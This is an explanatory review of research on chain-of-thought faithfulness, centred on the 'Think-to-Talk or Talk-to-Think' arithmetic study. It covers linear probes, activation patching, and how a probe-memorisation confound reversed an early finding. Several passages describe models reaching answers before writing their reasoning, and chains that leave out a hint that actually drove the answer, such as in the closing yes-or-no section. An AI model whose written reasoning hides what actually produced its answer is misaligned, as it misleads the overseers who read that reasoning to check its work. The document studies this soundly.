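# When language models reach their answers: the "Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think" study

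## The question and the arithmetic test

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. The model may use that reasoning to reach its answer, or it may already have an answer by the time it has read the problem, in which case the written steps only explain that answer. A reader cannot tell which happened from the text, because it can be the same word for word in both cases.

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, December 2024) named the two cases and looked for them inside the models. In talk-to-think, the model works out its answer while it writes. In think-to-talk, the model has the answer first and the written reasoning explains it afterwards. This first version of the study reported that the models solved simple sub-problems before they began to write and harder ones while writing. After stricter tests, the later version, *LLMs Faithfully and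 Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), reverses the finding about simple sub-problems and concludes that the models do every needed calculation during the written reasoning.

The difference matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to decide whether to believe its answer. If the model had its answer before writing its explanation, the explanation can be fluent and correct without showing how the model reached that answer.

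### Chains of thought, hidden states and probes

The written reasoning is usually called a chain of thought, or CoT. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, and got models to produce it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model, which has 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), reached the best score at the time on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. So writing the steps helps, at least on hard problems, but this result doesn't show what the steps do on a problem the model could have solved without them.

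To look for an answer before it appears in the text, one has to look at the model's internal numbers. A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, or single digits and signs. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, it assigns a probability to each token given all the tokens before it, so that the probability of a whole text is a product. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ this gives

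$$P(a, b, c) = P(a)\, P(b \mid a)\, P(c \mid a, b).$$

Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the token's hidden state, a long list of numbers. The model converts the hidden state at the last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In this design, the hidden state at one token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If a problem starts with A=1+B, the model cannot compute A at that point because B has not been given. After B's equation, it could in principle compute both values immediately, in the hidden states of the problem text, or later, in the hidden states of the chain of thought.

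People can't interpret hidden states by looking at them, so researchers commonly use a probing classifier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. If the classifier succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the representations carry information about the property. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had earlier proposed a deliberately weak classifier, the linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe can only weight the numbers in the hidden state and add them up, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

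Belinkov stresses that probes have limits. A linear probe will miss a value that the model encodes nonlinearly. It can also detect a value that the model stores but never uses, so Kudo and his co-authors also ran activation patching, which replaces hidden states to see whether the output changes.

### What can depend on what

Three dependences are possible among a problem, a chain of thought and a final answer. The answer may depend on the problem directly, rather than through the chain. The chain may depend on the problem, including on whatever the model worked out about it before beginning to write. The answer may also depend on the chain. An ordinary language model can combine all three, because each token it writes can depend on all the text before it.

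In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted models by which links they found between the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer. In the ideal case, a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. In what they call a common cause, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, which have no link between them. They tested for the links by changing one part while holding another constant, either putting wrong numbers into the reasoning or adding a false hint about the answer to the instruction.

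GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, relied on its chain of thought for word problems but seems to have ignored it for addition. On the GSM8K word problems, wrong numbers in the chain cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while a false hint in the instruction made almost no difference (74.6%). On the addition of long numbers, its accuracy stayed within two points of 78.2% whether the chain was perfect or corrupted, but the false hint cut it to 22.8%. A result on one kind of task may therefore not hold for another.

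The published version of the arithmetic study tests whether the answer depends directly on the problem and whether it depends on the chain. It does not test how the chain depends on the problem. Kudo and colleagues justify this choice by noting that users typically see the chain and the answer, so the link between them matters most for how far users can rely on the model.

The study uses a narrow sense of faithfulness. In general, a chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer, but the study asks only whether the final answer depends on the chain. Suppose a hint in the prompt pushes a model towards a wrong answer, and the model writes a chain that arrives there, then takes its answer from the last line. The answer depends on the chain, but the chain leaves out the hint, which is the real reason for the answer. A test of the link between chain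 and answer would not reveal that omission.

### The equations

The test problems are based on those in an earlier paper by several of the same authors, *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?* Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023) trained an older generation of models on strings of small equations such as A=1, B=2, C=A+2, C=?. The equations could come in any order, and some were distractors that didn't affect the answer. Those models struggled most when they had to keep the result of one calculation and use it in another. The newer study needs problems that require this skill, because solving them involves a definite moment when the model arrives at an intermediate result.

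The newer problems use simpler numbers. Each equation sets a variable equal to a digit, to the sum or difference of two digits, or to the sum or difference of a digit and another variable. Every variable has a value from 0 to 9, and each problem ends with a question about one of them. The problems have five levels, which differ in the number of calculations, the number of postponed variables (those whose value the model cannot yet work out when they first appear) and whether they include a distractor.

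| Level | Example | Calculations needed | Postponed variables | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The examples use capital letters and plus signs for clarity; the real items vary the letters, digits and signs. Levels 2 and 3 need the same amount of arithmetic and differ only in the order of the equations. Level 4 is Level 3 with an irrelevant equation added, and Level 5 is Level 3 with one more calculation. Level 1 is a useful check on the probes because the problem gives the value of B as 2, which any good probe should find.

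Level 3 serves as the main example. Given A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?, the model should write six equations, in this order:

| The model writes | What the equation does |
|---|---|
| A=1+B | restates the first equation of the problem |
| B=2+3 | restates the second |
| B=5 | gives the value of B |
| A=1+B | repeats the equation for A |
| A=1+5 | puts 5 in place of B |
| A=6 | gives the answer |

The first two equations only restate the problem, and no new number appears until the third. "Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think" counts everything up to the last equals sign as the chain and only the final digit as the answer.

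Because the chain of thought includes restating the equations, the model processes them a second time, this time with the question already in its context. If the value 5 appeared in the hidden states while the model was copying B=2+3, the study would count it as computed during the chain of thought, although no result had yet appeared in the text.

The prompt also determines the form of the chain. It contains three worked examples from the same level, with other numbers and letters, and the model follows their pattern. At Level 2, the pattern starts from the variable in the question, whatever the order of the equations. At Level 4, it leaves out the distractor, so the model can infer from the examples that it will never need C. Kudo and colleagues accept this artificial setup because it gives them more control. Unlike ordinary prose, all problems at one level have exactly the same layout,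 so a given position always plays the same role and the researchers can compare thousands of problems token by token.

The researchers tested nine open models released in 2024, with between 3 and 34 billion parameters. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, including one specialised in mathematics. Two were Yi1.5 models from the Chinese company 01.AI, two were Llama models from Meta, and one was Mistral-Nemo from the French company Mistral. Eight of the nine scored at least 98% on every level, under a rule that counts an item as correct only if both the whole chain and the answer match. The smallest, Llama3.2-3B, scored over 90% on the first four levels but 38% on Level 5. If a value is missing from the hidden states of the other eight, it is therefore very unlikely to be because the model could not do the arithmetic.

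### Reading a digit from a hidden state

"Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think" numbers tokens from the start of the chain, which is position 0. Tokens in the problem have negative positions, and later tokens in the chain and answer have positive ones. The paper numbers whole equations the same way. In the Level 3 example, the problem's A=1+B is equation −3, its B=2+3 is equation −2, the question is equation −1, and the written equations run from 0 to 5.

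For each token position $t$, layer $l$ and variable $v$, they train a separate linear probe. It takes the hidden state $h_{t,l}$ and predicts the variable's value:

$$\hat{v}_{t,l} = \underset{k \in \{0,\dots,9\}}{\arg\max}\; \left( W_{t,l,v}\, h_{t,l} + b_{t,l,v} \right)_k$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with ten rows, one for each digit, and $b$ is a list of ten offsets. Multiplying the hidden state by $W$ and adding $b$ gives ten scores, and the probe predicts the digit with the highest score. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the language model. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and a Level 3 item with its chain is about fifty tokens long, so two variables require well over two thousand probes for this one model and level.

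The study trains each probe on 10,000 problems and tests it on 2,000 new ones. No arithmetic expression appears in both sets, so if 1+2 occurs in a training problem, it occurs in no test problem. Otherwise, a probe could do well by memorising. The hidden state after B=2+3 might encode only the digits 2 and 3, but a probe trained on that pair often enough could learn to output 5, which would look as if the model had done the addition.

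From the test scores the authors compute the earliest position at which a value can be read:

$$t^*(v) = \min \{\, t \mid \max_l \, \mathrm{acc}(t,l,v) > \tau \,\}$$

$t^*$ is the first token where the best probe across all layers has an accuracy above the threshold $\tau$. The main experiments set $\tau$ at 90%, and the study repeated the analysis with thresholds from 85% to 95%. A negative $t^*$ means that the value was readable before the chain began.

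Each variable also has an earliest position at which a model could determine its value. In the Level 3 example, this is equation −2 for both variables, because B=2+3 gives B, and A then follows from the preceding equation. A model that solved the problem as it read would have both values by then, before reaching the question. This lower bound is useful to compare with the $t^*$ obtained from the probes.

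A threshold throws information away, however. If a probe were right half the time, it would be doing far better than the 10% that blind guessing yields among ten equally common digits, yet $t^*$ would treat the value as absent. The authors therefore also report pre-CoT accuracy, the best score that any probe for the variable reaches at any layer and any token before the chain begins:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\prec \mathrm{CoT}}(v) = \max_{t<0,\; l} \, \mathrm{acc}(t,l,v)$$

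A matching figure covers position 0 onwards. Taking the maximum over so many probes favours think-to-talk, since one good layer at one token of the problem is enough to produce a high score. A low pre-CoT accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that the value was not present, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect.

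## What the probes found and why the finding reversed

In the first version of the study, probes could read B from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states on nearly every Level 3 problem before the model began its chain of thought (CoT). In the published version, the best probe could read it on about half of them. The table compares the pre-CoT accuracies for three values.

| Value in Qwen2.5-7B | Calculations needed | First version | Published version |
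|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, B (as in B=2+3) | 1 | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| Level 3, A (as in A=1+B) | 2 | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| Level 4, C (the distractor, as in C=4+5) | 1 | 99.1% | 43.7% |

In the first version, the probes could recover B as early as the last digit of its own equation, the earliest point at which any model could compute it. Kudo and colleagues took this to mean that the model did the sum as it read. The probes could recover A, which takes two calculations, only during the chain of thought, so the first version's conclusion was mixed.

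In the published version, every value the model has to calculate for its answer passes the 90% threshold only after the chain begins, at every level. Broken probes don't explain the drop, because at Level 1, where the problem gives the value of B, they still read it with 100% accuracy in all nine models. At Level 3, pre-CoT accuracy for B ranges across the nine models from 28.9% in Mistral-Nemo to 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. The order of the equations also makes little difference. At Level 2 the one-step sum comes first, yet Qwen2.5-7B's pre-CoT accuracy for it is 49.2%.

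### Four texts and one new rule

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* appeared as a preprint in December 2024. Kudo and colleagues repeated its main results in an April 2025 revision and reported the reversal in another that September. They published the paper in March 2026 as *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* in the Findings of EACL, a European computational linguistics conference.

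The first and published versions use the same models and probe settings, but the published version adds a rule that no arithmetic expression may appear in both the training and the test problems. Kudo and colleagues say they introduced it to stop the probe from "simply memorizing (sub-)answers". They do not discuss the earlier result or say why it changed. The arithmetic makes it plausible that the new rule caused the reversal, but this is an inference from comparing the two texts.

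### How a probe could learn the sums

There are only 110 expressions to learn. Two digits can add up to 9 or less in 55 ways, and subtracting one digit from another gives 0 or more in another 55. If the 10,000 training problems spread these expressions evenly, each appears about 90 times, always with the same result. Training goes through the whole set 10,000 times.

A probe can memorise a list that short even if the model has not done the addition, as long as each expression produces a different hidden state. A hidden state in these models contains several thousand numbers, which is plenty for even a linear probe to tell 110 cases apart.

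Linear probes do memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from an older language model called ELMo. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. ELMo could not have encoded the random labels, so any success had to come from the probe. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points. Probes with an extra layer did no better on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random one, so their selectivity was only 4.5 points.

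Linear probes are safer than complex ones, but a linear probe could still learn arbitrary labels for a large vocabulary, so it might also memorise a much shorter list of 110 sums. The comparison is imperfect because a word's identity is easy to find in ELMo's first layer, whereas an expression spans several tokens that the model must combine before a probe can recognise it.

Memorisation would also explain why the first version found a difference between simple and harder sub-problems. To memorise A at Level 3, a probe needs the result for each combination of two equations. For a given value of B, there are $2(10 - B)$ ways to complete the equation for A with a single-digit result, which gives 1,210 combinations over all 110 expressions for B. If the training problems are spread evenly, each combination appears about eight times, compared with about 90 times for each expression for B. Having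 more results to memorise and fewer examples of each could by itself lower a probe's accuracy from 99.7% to 54.7%, even if the model treated A and B in the same way while reading.

The first version's result for the distractor is also consistent with the probes having memorised the sums. The model never needs C, yet the probes read it almost as well as B (99.1%). A probe that has memorised the sums would score well on any expression in the text, whatever the model does with it, so this result doesn't show that the model works out everything it reads.

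The first version included a check with two models trained from scratch, named Expert and General, but this check did not expose the problem. A possible reason is that the weakness was in the probe's data rather than in the models. Any model that can solve the equations must carry their digits and signs in its hidden states, whether it learned from scratch or from ordinary text. If the probe's training and test problems share expressions, the probe can look up the results in either kind of model.

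### Better controls

A control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense would have been more informative. One could assign a random digit to each of the 110 expressions, keep the overlap between training and test, and train the probes on those labels. If they scored close to 99%, the first version's 99.7% would be almost no evidence about whether the model had done the addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise concludes that when a probe's selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether it has relied on spurious features.

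The published version guards against memorisation in a different way, by keeping the test expressions out of the probe's training data. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe cannot beat chance on a control task for words absent from its training, because the labels are random. Similarly, a memorised table of expressions and values is useless for expressions the probe has never seen. To succeed, the probe needs something that 2+3 has in common with 1+4 and 7−2, such as the model's own record of the value 5.

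*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but argues that random labels can make a trivial task quite unlike natural language, for which the best probe is one that only memorises. The same objection applies to arithmetic, because addition has regularities that a random table lacks. A probe might therefore fail on random digits and still be able to do real sums on its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels given the hidden states. Two probes with equal accuracy can then get different scores if one needs much more effort to reach it.

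### What the lower scores mean

For A at Level 3, 17.9% is probably no better than guessing. Five of the nine models have a pre-CoT accuracy of exactly 17.8%, or about 356 of the 2,000 test problems. Five models would be unlikely to match so closely unless their best probes all predicted the same digit for every problem. If all 110 expressions were equally common, always predicting one digit would be right only 10% of the time, because exactly eleven expressions lead to each digit. But dividing the expressions between training and test can make one digit more common. The same thing seems to happen at Level 5, where four of the eight models in the paper's table score exactly 22.6% on B.

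The scores for B at Level 3 are harder to interpret. They vary between models and rise modestly towards the end of the equation B=2+3, reaching 67.4% in the highest case. Those hidden states contain some information about the sum, which might mean that the model has partly computed it, or has computed it in only some problems. But a linear probe can also add, so the probe may be computing the sum itself from the model's representations of the two numbers.

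Suppose a hidden state holds the two digits $a$ and $b$ as plain quantities that a weighted sum can recover. This is a realistic assumption, since Kudo and colleagues themselves cite work by Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), who found that language models encode numbers linearly. Let the probe learn this score for each digit $k$:

$$s_k = 2k(a+b) - k^2.$$

This is a legitimate linear probe, because for any fixed $k$ it only multiplies $a+b$ by a constant and adds an offset. The score can be rearranged as

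$$s_k = (a+b)^2 - (a+b-k)^2,$$

which is highest when $k = a+b$. For 2+3, the digits 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so the probe answers 5. The model has only had to remember the 2 and the 3. And because this probe has learned a rule instead of a table, it works just as well on expressions that it has never seen.

Subtraction gets in its way. The probe above needs $a-b$ when the sign is a minus, and it can't switch formulas. In fact no linear probe can get everything right from separate records of the first digit, the sign and the second digit. Take these four expressions:

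| Result 5 | Result 4 |
|---|---|
| 2+3 | 2+2 |
| 7−2 | 7−3 |

Both columns contain the same parts: a 2 and a 7 as first digits, a 2 and a 3 as second digits, one plus and one minus. A linear probe scores an answer by adding a contribution from each part, so its score for 5 minus its score for 4, added up over a column, is the same for both columns. To get all four problems right, the probe would need this total to be positive on the left and negative on the right, so it must get at least one wrong.

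This rules out a perfect score but still allows a moderate one. A probe that always added would be right on every addition and on the few subtractions that take away 0, which is a little over half of an even mix. The published 50.5% for B is therefore weak evidence that the model had computed anything before the chain. Separate accuracies for addition and subtraction would help settle this, but the published tables combine them.

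By the same argument, the first version's 99.7% could not have come from separate records of the digits and the sign, so the memorisation explanation also requires the hidden states to have mixed them in some way. Language models mix their inputs at every layer, though, and a mixture can distinguish 2+3 from 2+2 without containing either sum.

A low score is also ambiguous. The model might encode the value in a form that no linear probe can read, as Belinkov warned. Or it might encode the value weakly, while the probe learned to rely on features of particular digits that produce wrong readings on new sums. The test is also narrower than its 2,000 problems suggest, because they draw on only part of a list of 110 expressions, and the paper reports only one split of that list. However, probes trained the same way read B with 100% accuracy during the chain, on the same unseen sums. If Qwen2.5-7B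 held B in that form before the chain, the probes should have found it.

### Does the model skip the distractor?

The score is low for C, the variable that Level 4 problems never use. Kudo and colleagues also suggest from this that the model may have an efficient mechanism that leaves out unnecessary values, since its worked examples show that C isn't needed.

The accuracies from before the chain give this little support. In Qwen2.5-7B, pre-CoT accuracy is 47.7% for B, which the model needs, and 43.7% for C, the distractor. In Qwen2.5-32B, C is slightly ahead, at 64.4% against 62.8%. Some other models show a clearer gap in the expected direction, such as Yi1.5-34B, with 40.8% for B and 27.9% for C. The large difference comes later, when B reaches 100% in the chain and C, which the model never writes, falls to 23.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

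"Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think" also tested a different prompt, replacing the three worked examples from Level 4 with 50 randomly generated ones, so that the examples no longer all shared the test problem's layout. If the model had been skipping C because of that layout, C should have become easier to read. Pre-CoT accuracy for C stayed at 43.3%, which also suggests that the layout was not the reason.

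### When the values become readable

In the published version, B first passes the 90% threshold in Qwen2.5-7B at position 16. The written 5 is token 17 in the paper's numbering. Across the nine models, B passes the threshold between positions 15 and 18, always in the equation that states its value. By then the model has read the question and copied out B=2+3 for a second time, and the probes could not reliably read the sum during that copying. A also becomes readable in the equation where the model writes its value, which is the last one. Level 5 has one more calculation, and its three values become readable in the order the chain states them. This is the pattern expected from talk-to-think, in which each value becomes available around the point where the model has to write it.

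Llama3.2-3B, the weakest of the nine models, sometimes wrote a wrong value for B at Level 3, even though the probes often gave the right value at an earlier step. In one problem, B was 4 but the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may confuse calculated digits with digits copied from the problem because it stores them close together, but they do not establish the cause. If the probes are right, the hidden states held the correct value for a time, although the model wrote a wrong one.

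### Answering without written steps

The published result describes what the models do when their examples show every step, but it does not mean that they need every step. Kudo and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B the Level 3 problems with examples in two shorter formats. One format states only the two results (B=5, A=6), and the other gives only the final answer (A=6).

| Format of the examples | Correct answers | Pre-CoT accuracy, B | Pre-CoT accuracy, A |
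|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Results only | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| Final answer only | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

With no written steps, the model still answered 77.8% of the problems correctly. Each problem takes two calculations, so the model can often do both without writing them down. It also seems to start calculating earlier when it has less to write. The problems have the same form in all three rows, but A is more than twice as readable before the output begins when the examples go straight to the answer. A probe that does its own adding could inflate all of these scores, but it would not obviously favour the shorter formats.

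In the answer-only format, neither value passed the 90% threshold at any position. "Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think" interprets this as a sign that when a model cannot solve a problem, its hidden states may not contain the answer in a linearly readable form. But the model was right 77.8% of the time, so a probe that tracked its final answer perfectly would also score 77.8%. The best probe for A reached 80.7%, after the output had begun. The failure to reach 90% is therefore weak evidence about the problems the model did solve.

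Models can do much less of the work on harder problems before they start writing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared written reasoning with immediate answers in an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B. The model scored 90% on the GSM8K word problems with a chain of thought and 20% without one. On a set of longer arithmetic expressions, it scored 89% and 2%. The Level 3 equations are small enough that the model could have worked out many of the answers before writing, so they are a fair test for think-to-talk. With the full chain available, the probes found no sign that it had done so for A.

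## What happened when hidden states were replaced

Because a probe can find a value that the model never uses, Kudo and colleagues turned to activation patching to test for use.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the method, which uses two prompts and three runs of the model. Suppose the source problem is A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?, with the answer 6, and the destination problem is A=1+B, B=2+4, A=?, with the answer 7. In the first run, the model solves the source problem and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the second, it solves the destination problem without interference and answers 7. In the third, it solves the destination problem again, but the researcher overwrites its hidden states at certain tokens and layers with the saved ones. The inserted states then affect the model's computation at higher layers and later tokens. If the model now answers 6 instead of 7, the inserted states carried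 enough information to change the answer.

It can be hard to say what that something was. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a successful patch locates only what differs between the two prompts. Their example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in hidden states from a sentence about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in states from an Italian version of the same sentence shows where it handles the language. The two arithmetic problems above differ in the last digit of B's equation, and therefore in the values of B and A, so a patch that turns 7 into 6 could have carried any of these three differences.

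### Three tests of the early sub-answer

Kudo and colleagues reported three patching tests in the April 2025 revision, when they still believed that the model worked out B while reading the problem. They used Qwen2.5-7B and 2,000 Level 3 problems. Their probes at the time could decode B from the last digit of its equation and from the separator after it (positions −5 and −4), so they simultaneously replaced the hidden states of both tokens in every layer from 12 up. For comparison, they replaced the states of the three tokens in the question, A=?, where the probes had done poorly.

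In the first two tests, the model then wrote its own chain of thought. In the third, the researchers used forced decoding, in which they fed the model the destination problem's original chain as if the model had written it. In the example, the forced text gives B=6 and A=1+6, although the replacement states come from a problem in which B is 5.

| Hidden states replaced | Chain of thought | Answer became that of the source problem | Answer stayed the same |
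|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of B's equation, and separator | The model's own | 100% | 0% |
| The question | The model's own | 0% | 100% |
| Last digit of B's equation, and separator | Forced | 0% | 100% |

Kudo and colleagues concluded that the early sub-answers affected the final answer indirectly. In their view, the model works out B early, uses it to write the chain, and then takes its answer from the chain. If the early value had gone straight to the answer, the patch should have changed the answer even when the chain was forced, but it never did.

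### A stored sum or a copied digit

The hidden states replaced in the first test may not have held a sum. They belong to the last digit of B's equation and the separator, and the source problem differs from the destination problem only in that digit. The chain starts by restating both equations, so the model has to copy the digit from the problem. If it copies from the replaced states, it writes B=2+3 instead of B=2+4, adds correctly to get B=5, and answers 6. In that case, the patch succeeds every time, although the model did no addition before the chain.

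This is an inference from the design of the test, and it holds only if the model does the copying in layer 12 or later, because the patch left the lower layers alone. That is plausible, since those layers make up more than half of the model's 28, but the test doesn't establish it. Both explanations fit all three rows of the table. The question contains no digit of B's equation, so replacing the question's states would not disturb the copying, and a forced chain leaves the model nothing to copy.

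Other pairs of problems would separate the two explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts when A=1+B in both problems. The first row is the kind of pair the study used.

| Source problem | Destination problem | Answer if the patch carries the sum | Answer if the patch carries the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B=2+3 | B=2+4 | 6 | 6 |
| B=1+3 | B=2+3 | 5 | 6 |
| B=1+4 | B=2+3 | 6 | 7 |

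In the second row, the two problems have the same last digit but different sums, while in the third row they have the same sum but different last digits. The chains would also help distinguish a stored sum from a copied digit. With the study's own pairs, a stored sum should produce the inconsistent text B=2+4, B=5, and a copied digit should produce B=2+3, B=5. The study's two rates count only the final answer, which is 6 in both cases.

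The copied digit now looks like the better explanation, since the stricter probes could not reliably read B at those positions. The third test's result holds under either explanation, because the patch never overrode the text of the chain. The authors later reversed their view of when the model computes B, but they already had evidence in April 2025 that the final answer follows the chain.

### Patching the problem and the chain

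For the published version, Kudo and colleagues patched the whole text instead of a few chosen tokens. They divided the hidden states into a grid, with each cell covering one equation and one block of four layers, and replaced one cell at a time. For the final answer, the grid for Qwen2.5-7B has nine equations and seven blocks, which means 63 patches for each of 2,000 Level 3 problems.

"Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think" examined three tokens in the model's output: the 5 in B=5, the 5 in A=1+5, and the final 6. For each one, the researchers forced the chain up to that point and let the model write only that token. The source and destination problems could now differ in more than one digit. In the paper's example, the source problem is A=1+B, B=2+4 (answer 7), and the destination problem is A=2+B, B=1+3 (answer 6). The success rate is how often the model writes the digit that would be correct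 for the source problem.

The final answer depended strongly on the chain and only slightly on the problem text. Within the chain, each token depended on the most recent place that held what the model needed:

- For the 5 in B=5, patching worked on the chain's copy of B=2+3, just before it. Patching the same equation in the problem had almost no effect.
- For the 5 in A=1+5, patching worked on B=5. It had almost no effect on B=2+3 in the problem.
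- For the final 6, patching worked near the end of the chain.

Kudo and colleagues call this a recency bias. The model could get the 5 in A=1+5 by reusing the result it had already written, B=5, or by going back to the written B=2+3 and adding again. Replacing hidden states had a strong effect only at B=5, so they conclude that the model probably reuses the result. If so, the model needs the written B=5 to calculate A, whether or not anyone reads it.

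Patching also worked within the equation the model was writing, but these patches are less informative than those on earlier equations. By the time the model reaches the equals sign before an answer, its top layers hold the digit it is about to write, so replacing their hidden states will change that digit however the model arrived at it.

When the output is the final answer, the success rate can also miss cases where the model used the problem text. In the example above, suppose a patch replaces only the problem's B=1+3 with B=2+4. If the model went back to the problem and recalculated, it would get B=6 and then A=2+6=8. That is neither the source answer, 7, nor the original answer, 6, so the success rate would count it as a failure. A low success rate for final answers is therefore good evidence that the model did not pick up a finished answer from the problem, but weaker evidence that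 it ignored the problem. A second measure, how often the output stays the same, would catch such cases. Kudo and colleagues plot it in an appendix but base their argument on the success rate. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the patching method can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

The two intermediate tokens do not have this problem. B depends on only one equation, so patching that equation supplies everything needed to produce the source problem's value. If the model were reading B from the problem text, patching B=2+3 there should have changed the 5 in B=5 and the 5 in A=1+5. It almost never changed either. This is better evidence than the result for the final answer.

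The result is clearest in the general-purpose Qwen models. In the Yi, Llama and Mistral models, the 5 in B=5 depended weakly on the problem text, and Kudo and colleagues also list Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an exception within its family. The patch replaced the whole equation, including its digits, so this dependence could come from the models using the original digits as well as the copy, rather than from a stored sum. All the models showed broadly the same overall pattern, with the final answer depending mainly on the chain.

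### What a forced chain can show

In the patched runs, the problem's hidden states come from one set of equations and the chain's text from another, so the two conflict, whereas in normal use they agree. The experiment therefore shows which one the model follows when they disagree. It is less informative about whether the model has a second way to reach the answer if the first fails.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, a circuit that switches on if either of two inputs is on. Disturbing one input changes nothing as long as the other still works, so both can look unimportant when a researcher tests them one at a time. They add that backup routes in language models tend to be incomplete. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, and the remaining loss was large enough to notice.

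Qwen2.5-7B could solve most Level 3 problems without written steps, so it must have some route to the answer that bypasses the chain. The patching results show that this route, if it operates at all when the model writes a full chain, does not override the written steps. This is useful to someone who relies on the chain, because it means the answer would have been different if the written steps had been different.

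The layout of the chain makes this result more likely. The chain repeats both equations first, so the problem text is redundant by the time the model writes B=5. The result shows which copy of B=2+3 the model uses, namely the newer one. If the chain didn't restate the problem, the model would have to get its digits from the original equations, and patching the problem text would almost certainly have a larger effect.

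Forcing the chain also prevents a model that settles on an answer early from letting that answer shape the chain, because the researchers have fixed the wording. Even if an early answer would normally shape the chain, patching the question would do nothing in a forced-chain test, patching the end of the chain would change the answer, and the results would look like the published ones. In the April 2025 tests, the same patch to the same two tokens changed the answer in every problem when the model wrote its own chain, and in none when the chain was forced. The patch probably just made the model miscopy a digit, but a forced chain would have hidden a more interesting influence equally well.

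Kudo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and contrast their design with steering experiments on other tasks, in which the model writes its chain freely after researchers alter its hidden states. In the abstract, they nevertheless write that the chains can be regarded as "faithful reflections of the model's internal computation". The patching tests support a narrower claim, that the final answer depends on the chain, especially its latest steps. Kudo and colleagues come closer to this claim in their conclusion, where they write that the chain is faithful to the answer "at least in our controlled experimental settings".

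Kudo and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. First, their equations are far less varied than ordinary language, and the result might be different on a task so simple that the model doesn't need a chain. Second, replacing an equation's hidden states replaces the value of interest along with whatever else those states hold about the text, and the authors say they cannot fully rule out noise from this.

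The equations also leave the model little room to write a chain that justifies an answer it has already chosen. The worked examples fix the order of the steps, and each step has only one correct result, so a chain that led to a wrong answer would have to contain a visible mistake. An open-ended question allows many plausible chains, and a model could choose one that suits an answer it already had. Researchers would have to let the model write the chain itself to detect that.

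## Evidence from other tasks and other models

The arithmetic study found no sign that models reach their answers before they write out the steps. On some other tasks they do, most clearly on yes-or-no questions that a model can answer largely from general knowledge.

### Yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, whether a conclusion follows from facts about the order of objects, whether a social action is acceptable, and whether a sentence contains an anachronism.

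The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its chain of thought. Cox and his co-authors averaged these states over the training questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference as a direction. A new question scores highly if its hidden state points along that direction. The researchers report the AUC, which is the chance that a question the model will answer "yes" outscores one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

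Across the five models, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. It was at least 0.98 on the other two tasks. When the researchers mapped the probe's directions to vocabulary, they found words such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social actions. They infer that the probe detects a general concept that determines the answer, rather than a stored choice such as "my answer is A".

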